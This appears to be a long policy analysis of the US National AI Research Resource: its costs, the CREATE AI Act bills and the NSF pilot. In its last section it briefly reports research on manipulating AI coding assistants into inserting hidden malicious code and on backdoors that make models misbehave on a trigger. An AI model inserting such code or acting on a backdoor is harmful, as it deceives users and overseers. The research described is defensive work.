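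### What the money would have bought

The Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Its own figures add up to slightly more, $2.65 billion:

- $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources;
- $370 million for the operating entity;
- $30 million for outside evaluators.

About 85 percent of the money would have gone to resource providers. Agencies would have spent $750 million on a new batch of equipment every two years and kept each batch for six, so that a third of the equipment was always fairly new. No single award could exceed $200 million. The Task Force expected $90 million of a $200 million award to pay for the machine and $110 million to cover electricity, maintenance and staff over six years.

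The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to provide 48 to 60 million hours of computing a year when service began, on machines with four GPUs each. That would have been enough to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each, or about six weeks on four GPUs. Based on the timings of Khandelwal and colleagues, a user with A100s could have trained Pythia-1B twice in that time. Alternatively, 25,000 people could have had the same allotment, and up to 40 teams a year could have worked at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. At full size, the NAIRR would have had three times this capacity, enough for 150,000 people. For the typical academic in the survey, this would have been a decent but not transformative improvement.

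The budget might not have covered so many people. The Task Force took one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021, adjusted it for unmet demand, and arrived at a cost of about $53 million per 1,000 users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would pay for about 42,000 users. The Task Force assumed that an average NAIRR user would need as much computing as a typical researcher on existing machines, so lighter use can't explain the difference. Cheaper and faster chips might explain much of it, but the Task Force didn't show that calculation.

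It also drafted a bill that would have authorized $440 million for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2028. S.4441 follows the draft closely in places, including most of the list of eligible users and the requirement for a free tier, but it leaves out the $440 million.

### The risk of strengthening the cloud companies

In October 2021 two research groups critical of the technology industry, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), urged the Task Force in a submission to recommend against shared computing infrastructure altogether. They argued that the NAIRR, which was supposed to "democratize" AI, would make the biggest companies more powerful. They reasoned that only a handful of companies own computing on the scale that modern AI uses, and that no public body could build an equivalent in the short or medium term, so the NAIRR would have to license capacity from those companies. Public money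 would then flow to them, a generation of researchers would learn to work with their tools, and governments would find it harder to regulate them.

The two groups could quote the NAIRR's supporters. Etchemendy had told *Science* that building something like a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years, and that commercial cloud providers were the ones innovating. They wanted the money to go to scholarships for underrepresented students and to research on AI's effects on society, much of which doesn't need large computers.

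Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, repeated her doubts about the NAIRR in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), after the pilot had begun. When a later proposal called for $32 billion of public money for AI research, she and her co-director, Kak, warned that it "risks further consolidating power" in the companies that own AI infrastructure.

The Task Force had the 2021 submission and consulted Kate Crawford of AI Now as an expert, but its report contains no direct reply. It accepted that access to compute had become concentrated in large companies and a few rich institutions. It then treated those companies as suppliers that the NAIRR would have to manage. Several features of its plan would have limited their hold:

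- at least 18 resource providers at full size, so that no one supplier was indispensable;
- the $200 million cap on each award;
- a standard software environment that would work on every provider's machines, which makes it easier to leave one;
- a general policy of open-source software.

But the Task Force put no limit on the share of the budget that could go to cloud companies. It told the operating entity to negotiate discounted contracts with them, and it suggested that companies might donate tools or computing in exchange for access to the NAIRR.

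AI Now and Data & Society went too far when they ruled out any public alternative. NSF already paid for university supercomputers, and the Task Force's cost estimate drew on that kind of spending. Owning hardware is also often cheaper than renting it. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. If the first figure covers only the purchase, adding running costs at the Task Force's ratio would bring it to roughly $440,000, still well below the price of renting. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes commercial cloud services as good enough for leading research and useful when a project needs a lot of compute for a short time, but usually "prohibitively expensive". To limit spending, NAIRR would buy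 most of its capacity and rent the rest for peaks in demand.

The sums were also small for the companies. The plan set aside $375 million a year for all resource providers combined. The Task Force reported that private investors put about $93.5 billion into AI in 2021. Even if cloud companies had won every award, their yearly income from the plan would have equaled about 0.4 percent of that investment.

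Dependence on companies is a more serious worry than money. A researcher whose project runs on one company's credits may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it, and a company that donates compute can stop. The plan's safeguards do little about this. But academics already depend on these companies without a NAIRR, and rejecting it would not change that. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. They expect researchers who can't afford to train large models to keep studying whatever models companies release.

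Publicly owned machines would make researchers more independent, but not completely, since all the chips Khandelwal's team tested come from one company, Nvidia. How far the objection applies depends mostly on how much of the NAIRR's capacity the public owns. The Task Force didn't specify that share, and neither does S.4441.

### Public budgets and frontier training runs

A different objection is that no plausible public budget could keep up with the companies, whoever owned the machines. If training compute doubles every five months, it grows about 28-fold in two years, the plan's interval between purchases, and more than 20,000-fold in six years, the planned life of each machine. Better chips account for some of that growth, and the NAIRR would get those too, but companies have also been buying far more chips.

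The Task Force's targets were already behind the leading companies' models when it published them. It hoped to support 40 teams a year working at the scale of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to have one machine for models with a trillion parameters. Google, by its own account, had built a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to compute, but the plan clearly would not have brought universities level with the leading companies.

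Supporters can reply that most research doesn't need a frontier training run. In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70 to 80 percent of academics used their chips to adjust existing models, run them or train small ones, and 57 percent used them to analyze models. Only 17 percent trained language or other models from scratch in the way companies do, and all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters. But this is limited evidence of what academics need, because researchers tend to choose projects that their hardware can handle. Khandelwal's team concluded that most respondents would run experiments requiring more computing power if they had the hardware.

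Citation data is also inconclusive. Hao and colleagues found that papers that used more compute got more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading conferences on language processing and reached the conclusion in its title. Both can be right, since compute could raise citations on average without doing so for every paper. The link may also exist because well-funded groups get both more chips and more attention.

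A better argument for the NAIRR is that a lot of valuable work needs more than four chips but less computing power than frontier models do. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text. Researchers at first attributed much of its performance to its training objective, which rewards the model for pairing each image with the right caption. Later, more controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Such experiments involve training several versions of a model and changing one thing at a time. That takes more computing power than most academic groups have, though not a record-breaking computer, and a company with a working product has less reason to do it.

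Besiroglu and colleagues would give priority to this kind of research, which companies are likely to neglect. Their list includes working out how large models reach their answers, making them safer and more secure, and building models for neglected diseases or languages with few speakers. Much of that work can start from open models, at a scale the Task Force's plan would have covered. But to test the newest closed models, outsiders need the company's permission more than they need chips. For such testing, Besiroglu and colleagues recommend formal access programs and independent audits, neither of which a larger NAIRR could provide by itself.

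## The 2023 bill and why it lapsed

The first CREATE AI Act followed the Task Force's plan much more closely than S.4441 does. Martin Heinrich introduced it in the Senate as S.2714 on 27 July 2023. Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced an identical House bill, H.R.5077, the next day, and it gathered 66 cosponsors from both parties. A Democrat led the Senate bill because Democrats held the chamber at the time. Young took over as lead sponsor in 2026, under a Republican majority.

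### Three bodies in charge

The 2023 bill divided control among a steering subcommittee, an office at NSF and an outside operator, as the Task Force had proposed. The director of OSTP would have chaired the subcommittee and picked its members from an existing committee of federal agencies that work on AI. The subcommittee would have approved the operating plan, requested the budget and helped choose the operator. Each agency on it could have given the operator machines, data or money.

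The NSF office would have supervised the operating entity, which would have run the portal and helped users, as in the Task Force's plan. The entity would also have hired specialists in fields such as data science, privacy and civil rights. According to the sponsors' fact sheet, it would have handled purchases of computing and data as well.

The three bodies' duties overlapped a good deal. For example, the operating entity would have recommended indicators of the NAIRR's performance, the steering subcommittee and the NSF office would have defined them together, and advisory committees would have commented at both stages. The subcommittee would have evaluated the NAIRR every year, the office would have evaluated the operating entity, and an outside body would have carried out independent assessments. The subcommittee and the operating entity would each have published an annual report.

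The operator would also have taken part in many of the government's decisions. The 2023 bill directed the head of the NSF office to act "through the Director of the Operating Entity" when setting fees, appointing advisers and deciding who got compute. S.4441 gives such powers directly to the office.

### What the bill promised, and to whom

The bill had four purposes. Two concerned trustworthy AI and testing, and Heinrich's office still advertised them in 2026. The other two were to improve access for researchers and students, including groups historically underrepresented in science and technology, and to build up the country's research capacity.

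The bill required the computing resources to include commercial cloud services, machines on the providers' own premises and an interface for using AI models over the internet. NSF would have had to choose data repositories through competitive bidding, set up a shared "data commons" and explore ways to open federal statistics to users. The bill also required training, outreach to underrepresented groups and a catalog of open AI testbeds. All of this was "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NSF could have provided less if funding fell short.

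The eligibility rules were almost the same as those in S.4441. One difference is that the 2023 bill would have let the NSF and OSTP directors add whole categories of US institutions, while S.4441 would let them admit individual institutions. S.4441 doesn't require those institutions to be based in the United States, although their users would have to be.

The biggest difference for safety researchers was how the NAIRR would allocate compute. The 2023 bill required the operator to give "a significant percentage" of each year's compute to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness. Those projects would have had priority when requests exceeded supply. But the bill didn't define "significant", and its list ended with any other topic that showed a project to be in the public interest. A cancer study could have qualified under that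 last item, so the operator might have met the requirement without supporting much AI safety research.

The bill would also have required the operator to review applications and audit finished work for privacy, safety and ethical problems. It would have given employees, users and members of the public a confidential way to report violations of scientific integrity.

### The American Action Forum's assessment

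The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, found strengths and weaknesses in the bill in *CREATE AI Act of 2023: Building Tomorrow's Computer Lab*. It supported coordination among agencies because joint projects could reduce duplication in AI research and development, on which the federal government had spent more than $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2022. It also thought better computing would help universities and public bodies keep researchers whom companies might otherwise hire away. It considered the division of labor sensible in principle, since OSTP has experience setting strategy across agencies and NSF has experience managing research grants.

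Its main criticism was that the bill created too many "veto points". Authority was spread over three bodies and their advisers, so a decision to buy equipment could stall while each gave its view. The performance indicators support this criticism, since four groups would have had to discuss them before any measurement began.

The Forum also worried about diversity requirements. It conceded that the bill didn't specify how the NAIRR should serve underrepresented groups. But the Task Force had recommended building diversity into every part of the resource, and the Forum feared that NSF might, for instance, require every AI product to pass a test for unequal effects on different groups. It argued that this could discourage useful research and that the Supreme Court's recent ruling against affirmative action in college admissions might create legal trouble. This criticism was mostly about what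 NSF might add later, since the bill itself called for access and outreach, without quotas or such a test.

The last weakness was that agencies would pay for resources out of their own budgets. A budget shortfall at one agency could hurt a researcher's project, and agencies with large budgets could gain too much influence over which research went ahead.

The sponsors' funding plan partly supports this worry. Their fact sheet proposed that NSF pay for most of the NAIRR from the roughly $1 billion a year that the 2020 Act had authorized for its AI work, but NSF received only $700 million for AI research in fiscal year 2023. The $440 million a year for the NAIRR in the Task Force's draft bill would have taken more than 60 percent of that, so Congress would have had to increase NSF's AI budget or let the agency cut other AI research. The authorization also ran only through fiscal year 2025, so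 it would have expired around the time a NAIRR created in late 2024 had to open.

### The Senate committee vote

The bill went a year without a committee vote. The Senate Commerce Committee had planned to take it up in May 2024 but pulled it from the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). In July the chair, Maria Cantwell, wanted to hold votes on AI bills by the end of the month but wouldn't say which ones, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024).

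On 31 July the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CREATE AI Act (S.2714) by 19 votes to 7. *Executive Session* (2024) shows that the committee approved the day's other AI bills by voice vote, so the CREATE AI Act met more organized resistance than measures on testing, standards and education.

Young had offered a substitute text, and the version the committee approved already resembled S.4441 in part. It removed the steering subcommittee and gave most of its work to the NSF office, which would only have had to consult other agencies. It also removed the guaranteed share of compute for safety and related topics, the priority for such projects and the rules on scientific integrity. The committee, then controlled by Democrats, made these cuts 21 months before Young introduced S.4441.

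But the committee kept most of the checks on performance, including the indicators, the yearly review of the operator, the independent assessments and the safety audits. It made trustworthy AI a separate purpose. It also added a yearly report to Congress with a list of the projects that had used the NAIRR, and the provisions on open-source software and retaining fees that are now in S.4441. The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, welcomed the committee's approval in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), although the bill no longer set aside a share of compute for safety.

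### The case against the bill

The committee's published tally does not name the seven senators who voted no, and MeriTalk's report that day gave only the total. They were probably Republicans. DLA Piper described several Republican amendments to the AI bills that failed mostly along party lines, and the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened the meeting by attacking much of the agenda.

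Cruz's speech, which the committee released as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, is the fullest statement of the opposing view from that day. But it doesn't mention the CREATE AI Act, and the seven may have had other reasons. Cruz argued that the United States had prospered in the internet age because its government left entrepreneurs free to take risks. He said that private individuals had built AI "all without the government's help", and that Congress was now hearing that American AI could succeed only with that help.

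He accused some AI companies of exaggerating their products' dangers, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding the new bureaucracy. He called this regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the officials who are supposed to restrain it. In his view, consultants, contractors and the largest companies would benefit, and innovation would move to China. He wanted AI laws to be "incremental and targeted", like his own bill against fake sexual images of real people.

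Most of this is an argument against regulating AI companies, which S.2714 wouldn't have done. Its audits and ethics reviews applied to the NAIRR's own resources and to research that used them. The point about government help is more relevant, but the bill was meant for researchers who couldn't afford the companies' machines. The companies' success without subsidies doesn't show that those researchers could manage without help.

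The charge of capture has more merit. Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic endorsed the Senate bill, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI and Google among the House version's supporters. Several of these companies could expect to supply cloud computing or models to the NAIRR. From the left, AI Now and Data & Society had warned the Task Force about the same thing. But suppliers can profit from a program without gaining protection from competitors, and the NAIRR would have given compute to some small firms that might compete with them.

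### The House committee vote

The House Science Committee took up H.R.5077 on 11 September 2024 and approved it by voice vote. No member spoke against it in the transcript that Hendrix (2024) published in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The committee also accepted technical corrections that OSTP had asked for.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had helped lead the bill, said it would keep advanced AI research from becoming something only companies could afford. Universities publish their findings openly and check one another's work, he said, and the country would lose that if they could not afford the research. He put the cost of training the latest version of ChatGPT at more than $100 million and expected the next generation of models to cost more than $1 billion each.

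By his own figures, it would not have put universities level with the companies. The committee's version authorized $430 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, nearly $2.6 billion in total, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). A year's budget for the whole program would have covered less than half the cost of one such model.

Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote the substitute that members approved. Her text, published by House Science Committee Democrats as *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024), moved away from the Senate's version in several ways:

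- It kept the steering subcommittee, with the heads of OSTP and NSF and a rotating member from another agency as co-chairs.
- It dropped the separate office at NSF and gave the oversight to the agency's director.
- It required NSF to establish the NAIRR only if the director found the pilot successful and Congress provided money.

The Senate committee's version authorized no specific sum and required NSF to act within a year of enactment. The two bills had been identical in July 2023, but they now differed on who would govern the NAIRR, how much it could cost and whether NSF had to create it.

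### Why neither chamber voted

H.R.5077 made no further progress after the September committee vote, which the official bill history on GovInfo still lists as its latest action. Cantwell formally reported S.2714 to the full Senate on 17 December 2024, four and a half months after her committee approved it, and it was placed on the Senate's calendar as number 721. The 118th Congress ended 17 days later, and both bills lapsed. Cantwell filed no written report with S.2714, so the seven opponents had no committee report in which to explain their votes.

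The history on GovInfo records no reason for the lack of a floor vote. Lawyers who followed the bills had expected time to run out. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) called the chance of passage in an election year very slim, though Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had talked about openings in September and December. DLA Piper thought the calendar, not controversy, threatened the House bills and suggested attaching them to the annual defense bill or a spending package, but Congress did neither with the CREATE AI Act. These forecasts date from August and September, so they can't show what congressional leaders decided in December.

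Other explanations are inferences. The Senate often passes minor bills by unanimous consent, which takes almost no time but can be blocked by any one senator. With seven opponents on the committee, S.2714 was unlikely to pass that way, and a full debate would have taken scarce floor time. Even if both chambers had passed their bills, they would have had to settle the differences over money and governance.

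The November election may also have contributed to the bill's lapse. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and the House text cited that order by number in its test of the pilot's success. Republicans who liked the NAIRR had reason to wait a few weeks and write their own version.

The timing of the Senate filing suggests nobody expected a vote. A day after reporting S.2714, the committee reported another bill from the July meeting, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). Cantwell was probably clearing finished work before the session ended.

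### The 2023 and 2026 texts compared

The table sets the Senate bill as Heinrich introduced it in 2023 beside S.4441.

| | S.2714 (July 2023) | S.4441 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Governing bodies | Interagency steering subcommittee, NSF office, one operating entity, advisory committees | NSF office, outside operators if needed, one advisory committee |
| Purposes | Innovation and safe, reliable, trustworthy AI; access, including for underrepresented groups; research capacity; testing and evaluation | AI research and research that uses AI; workforce skills. Nothing on safety, testing or diversity |
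| Resources | Computing, data, education and testbeds, with detailed duties for each | Computing, data, software, models, testbeds and education, without detail |
| Eligible institutions | Colleges, nonprofits, executive agencies, federal research centers, federally funded small businesses | The same, plus Congress and agencies of the legislative and judicial branches |
| Priority for compute | "Significant percentage" for safety, ethics, security and other public-interest topics | None |
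| Fees | Optional, with a free tier | Optional, with a free tier; the NSF office keeps the income |
| Reporting and evaluation | Performance indicators, yearly evaluations, independent assessments, two annual reports | One annual report |
| Money | No sum | No sum |

The shorter text would be easier to carry out. NSF wouldn't need to assemble a new interagency body or get its approval for a budget, which addresses the Forum's complaint about veto points. NSF could also keep several operators and change the mix of resources as the technology changed, whereas the 2023 bill would have tied it to one operator and to services that seemed important that year. Dropping the language on diversity also removes a likely objection from a Republican Congress and administration.

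Other agencies would have less of a stake in the NAIRR under S.4441. The 2023 bill would have given them seats on the steering subcommittee and explicit permission to provide resources or funding. S.4441 would require the NSF office to coordinate their contributions, but they would have to use their existing powers to make them. If the Energy Department needed its supercomputers for its own scientists, it would have no formal role in the NAIRR to give it a reason to share them.

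The loss of oversight is more serious. Under the 2023 bill, an operator that kept researchers waiting for months could have lost its role at the yearly review. Under S.4441, NSF could write the same test into its agreements with operators, but Congress and the public would have no legal basis for insisting on it.

S.4441 also drops the safety audits, independent assessments and minimum cybersecurity standards that were still in the version the Senate committee approved in 2024. That version had already removed the steering subcommittee, the main source of delay, so Congress could restore these checks without bringing back the structure that the American Action Forum criticized.

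## The pilot NSF has run since 2024

While Congress worked on the first CREATE AI Act, NSF was already running a small version of the NAIRR. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the agency 90 days to launch a pilot. NSF opened it 86 days later, on 24 January 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations as partners. *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, NSF's launch announcement, describes the pilot as a proof of concept that would attract the investment needed for the full service. NSF could move this fast because most of the computers already existed, and their owners only had to lend time on them.

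The pilot has four parts. NAIRR Open handles most research requests, and NAIRR Classroom handles teaching and training. NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department, is for work on sensitive data such as health records. NAIRR Software is for finding ways to make programs run across the partners' different systems.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That April, the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that the bill faced new difficulties under his administration. NSF continued the pilot under its general powers but began to describe it differently. At the launch, NSF had talked about responsible AI and democratizing access. By April 2025, Katie Antypas, who directed the NSF office in charge of the pilot, was presenting the NAIRR as a way to drive American innovation and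 competitiveness (*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, 2025). A month later, NSF's evaluation plan for fiscal year 2026 linked the pilot to two of Trump's executive orders (NSF, 2025).

The White House then supported the NAIRR in its AI Action Plan. NSF had expected the pilot to end in January 2026, but the pilot was still taking applications that spring. The new operations center is now taking over parts of it.

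### How a researcher gets resources

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explain how to apply. The pilot accepts requests all year. Each request must have an AI component, and everyone who uses the resources must work through an eligible organization based in the United States. Only a few machines are limited to US citizens.

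A team with a full research project goes through six steps:

1. It picks computers, cloud credits or access to a model from a list on the pilot's website, or asks the staff to choose.
2. It writes up to three pages on its scientific goal, the compute it needs, the help it needs and its members' experience.
3. At least two reviewers read the proposal in a monthly round. They judge whether it fits the pilot's focus areas, whether it is ready and feasible, whether the team needs the pilot and has the right skills, and whether the estimate of compute makes sense.
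4. A committee with a representative from every resource provider matches the selected proposals to resources. It may reduce the amount or offer a different machine.
5. The team gets an answer within three months, and then needs one to three weeks to get set up.
6. It has up to 12 months to use the allocation, must report on its progress and must make its results public.

A start-up request is much quicker, with an answer within two weeks. It covers one resource for up to three months and needs at most a one-page attachment. Many applicants need this step because they can't estimate how much of a resource a large project will need until they have run a small part of it. Teachers apply separately. Some companies also offer "deep partnerships", in which their staff work with the researchers.

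The pilot doesn't pay for the research itself, and NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to have other funding for it. A professor without a grant could therefore receive thousands of chip-hours but be unable to pay anyone to use them.

Compute estimates are a common weak point in requests. Michael and Middelkoop show one request for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 chip-hours. The applicants cited earlier experiments that took 1,000 or 2,000 chip-hours but didn't explain how they got from those figures to 72,000. Another team, whose request the guide rates as excellent, had found that training its model once took 500 hours on an A100 and that an H100, a newer chip, was about twice as fast. It planned 200 training runs of 250 hours each, so it asked for 50,000 chip-hours on H100s, plus time on another type of chip. A group with four H100s of its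 own would need about 17 months to complete those runs.

Other requests are far smaller. In one sample request, a class of 150 students needs 3,000 chip-hours for its final projects. In another, a team wants $16,000 in credits to use OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions on a public data site. The guide rates that request as excellent too.

The pilot sets no upper limit on requests, and neither guide gives a typical award. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit partner that makes privacy software, reports that researchers had asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours by February 2025. Two months later, Antypas counted just over 600 requests. These figures suggest an average request of very roughly 170,000 GPU-hours, though a few huge requests probably account for much of the total.

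### Machines and donations

The table, based on the January 2026 guide by Dahan and colleagues, lists the main federally supported machines with Nvidia chips. H100s are the newest and most powerful chips listed.

| Machine | Run by | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 H100s |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), Illinois | 456 H100s |
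| Delta | NCSA, Illinois | 400 A100s, 400 A40s |
| Jetstream2 | Indiana University | 360 A100s |
| Frontera | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 360 RTX 5000s |
| Expanse | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 H100s, 208 V100s |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 H100s, 264 V100s |
| Anvil | Purdue University | 80 H100s, 64 A100s |
| Lonestar6 | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 48 A100s |

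Researchers can also try less common hardware, including two Cerebras systems in Pittsburgh and four kinds of AI accelerator at Argonne National Laboratory. The table shows the full size of each machine, but the pilot gets only part of it because pilot users share these computers with other scientists.

In 2024 CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first six federal computing resources had as much capacity as about 5,000 H100s. Summit, an Energy Department supercomputer with more than 27,500 GPUs, made up 87.5 percent of that. It was due to shut down in October 2024, and projects had to be big enough to use at least a fifth of the machine. Of the first 35 projects, 27 got time on NSF-funded machines instead, mostly on Delta, according to NCSA. By a rough count, the chips in the table have less raw capacity combined than Summit had.

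Companies filled some of the gap. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* gives the largest donations at the launch, and the last item on this list comes from Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025):

- Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud credits, as well as access to its models.
- Nvidia gave $30 million in support, $24 million of it as time on its DGX Cloud service.
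- OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions.
- Anthropic gave ten climate researchers access to its Claude model.
- Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave one million hours on H100s, as much as 114 chips can supply in a year.

Nvidia's donation was useful for the exclusive access it offered as well as its size. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* explains that a team could have a 32-node cluster to itself for weeks or months, whereas users of a university supercomputer normally share it. But by September 2025 the pilot had listed DGX Cloud, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud as "on pause", and all three were still on pause in January 2026. The guides give no reason, but the donations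 may have run out, since Nvidia had promised its support for two years. Either way, researchers who were planning to use those services had to look for something else, which is a risk of relying on donations for a national resource.

Antypas still thought the partnership with companies had worked very well, because it offered researchers more than public machines alone could. By the end of March 2025, 266 projects had resources from agencies and 172 had resources from industry, including some that had both.

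### Demand, acceptance and who applies

Axios (2024) reported that NSF expected to support 25 to 50 projects at first, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that it hoped to reach 400 eventually. The pilot had 35 projects in May 2024 and 350 in April 2025, and it passed 400 within two years of starting. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counted more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in spring 2026. That September, NSF put the total at over 800 research projects, while the San Diego Supercomputer Center reported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The center's figure is probably higher because it includes educators.

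Demand has outgrown the pilot's supply. The roughly 3,500 chips in the table could supply about 30 million hours a year if they ran nonstop and nobody else used them. Researchers requested 100 million hours, more than three times as much, in about the first year. That figure measures requests, so it suggests that compute is scarce, although OpenMined at one point takes it as a sign that compute is available. Some applicants surely asked for more than they needed, but reviewers would still have had to reject or cut back many requests.

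NSF's reports don't give an acceptance rate, but Antypas's figures from April 2025, 350 approved projects out of more than 600 requests, imply a rate of a little under 58 percent. The real rate may have been higher, because some of those requests were probably still under review. Approved teams also may not have received all the compute they wanted.

The pilot once told applicants on its website to expect a decision by the end of the month after they applied. The later guides allow up to three months. Actual waits may differ from these stated times. Antypas listed faster access among the lessons of the first year, and the pilot introduced two-week start-up requests later in 2025.

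The pilot has done less well at reaching new kinds of institution. OpenMined reports that 69 percent of requests came from top-tier R1 universities, 22 percent from other universities and colleges, and 5 percent from nonprofits. Allen and Taufer found that R1 researchers had made up about 71 percent of users on NSF's older shared machines. The comparison is loose because one figure covers requests and the other users, but the pilot doesn't seem to have changed the mix much in its first year. According to AIP, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who worked on the pilot at NSF, had named the number of underserved researchers reached as one of the main tests of success.

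### What the projects have produced

A large number of users doesn't show that the pilot has improved science. To find out, NSF would need to estimate what the same researchers would have done without it. NSF could do this by comparing teams that narrowly won an allocation with teams that narrowly missed one, since it has the applications from both.

NSF's evaluation plan for fiscal year 2026 was more modest. If it had the money and staff, NSF intended to interview people and review documents on one topic, either trustworthy AI, health, or environment and infrastructure. It would ask either what the pilot had taught NSF about building the full NAIRR or what early breakthroughs had come from the pilot. CSET's study is the most detailed outside assessment, but it measured the pilot's compute, not its results.

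A University of Michigan team used the pilot to build MIST, a family of models for discovering new materials. Blockchain News reports that the team used a cluster of 40 Nvidia chips and 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne. The typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, with four GPUs, would have needed almost six years to match the Polaris hours alone. The team probably could not have done this work on a normal university budget.

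The AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture is training a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases, using more than 134 million images paired with written descriptions. NSF says the descriptions make the model's answers more accurate and useful than those of tools that use images alone, but doesn't say how much more accurate they are or whether the model has reduced crop losses.

A Cornell team got a start-up allocation, the pilot's smallest type of research award, for KnotGym, a simulated 3D world in which an AI system looks at pictures of a rope and tries to tie, untie or reshape a knot. The researchers trained several kinds of AI on it and found that they untied simple knots well but did worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work at the NeurIPS conference. KnotGym has the clearest finding of the three projects, but it is also the one Cornell could most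 plausibly have done without the pilot.

NSF chose most of these examples to advertise the program. They show that good projects have used the pilot, but not how many of the other 800 projects went equally well.

### The AI Policy Network's argument

The AI Policy Network supports S.4441 because it could help make AI safer, while most supporters talk about access and competition. In a statement released by Senator Todd Young's office, the network's executive director, Daniel Colson, argued that a permanent NAIRR would advance new methods for testing and evaluating AI and provide more resources for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Colson considers this research necessary to prevent "the loss of control" over very capable systems. He also called independent evaluation of AI models a matter of national security and public safety.

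The argument is plausible, because companies have less reason than outsiders to publish bad news about their own products, and outsiders have less compute. But it depends on safety researchers getting a meaningful share of the NAIRR and being able to use that share to study the models that matter. The pilot has been running long enough to check both conditions.

### Safety projects in the pilot

The pilot started well on AI safety research. MeriTalk reported that its first call for proposals, in early 2024, was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The first 35 awards included work on the safety and security of language models, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024).

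Safety then became one topic among many. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page has an older list of focus areas, in which research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" appears beside cancer, farming, manufacturing and climate. The list in the September 2025 guide no longer has a focus area for safety or uses the word. Its closest item covers methods that help scientific discovery and "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". A safety proposal could still fit there, and the guides give benchmarking models for security and trust as an example of what the pilot is for.

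NSF's reports don't include a count of safety projects. Anyone could count them using the title and abstract the pilot publishes for each award, but the total would depend on what counts as safety. Stanford HAI describes an approved project on models for robots whose researchers want the robots to operate safely around people. That goal is very different from Colson's concern about losing control of AI.

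The projects NSF has highlighted are mostly about security. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into adding malicious code to a program while its output still looked normal. They found that such attacks were a real risk. A programmer who only checked whether the program worked might not notice the malicious code.

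Jeff Bilmes's group at the University of Washington studied backdoors, hidden weaknesses that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. According to the project's title, how well a backdoor can be removed depends on the objective used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Showing this requires training models with different objectives and comparing them, which few academic groups can afford.

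The project closest to alignment research is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University. It lets scientists inspect and change the internal workings of large language models while they run. For example, a researcher who suspects that one part of a model stores a certain fact can alter that part and see whether the model's answers change. The same method could help check whether a model's answers omit or contradict information stored inside it.

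The obstacle is the size of the models. Antypas said the project targets models with a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up two terabytes of memory, so just loading it would require more than 20 H100s. Few labs have that many. The project runs on shared machines, including DeltaAI with its 456 H100s, so that scientists elsewhere can do these experiments without buying a cluster. NSF treats the project as part of the national infrastructure in its own right, so the pilot deserves only some of the credit. Still, one such project can support many safety researchers, so the number of projects is a poor measure of how much the pilot has helped them.

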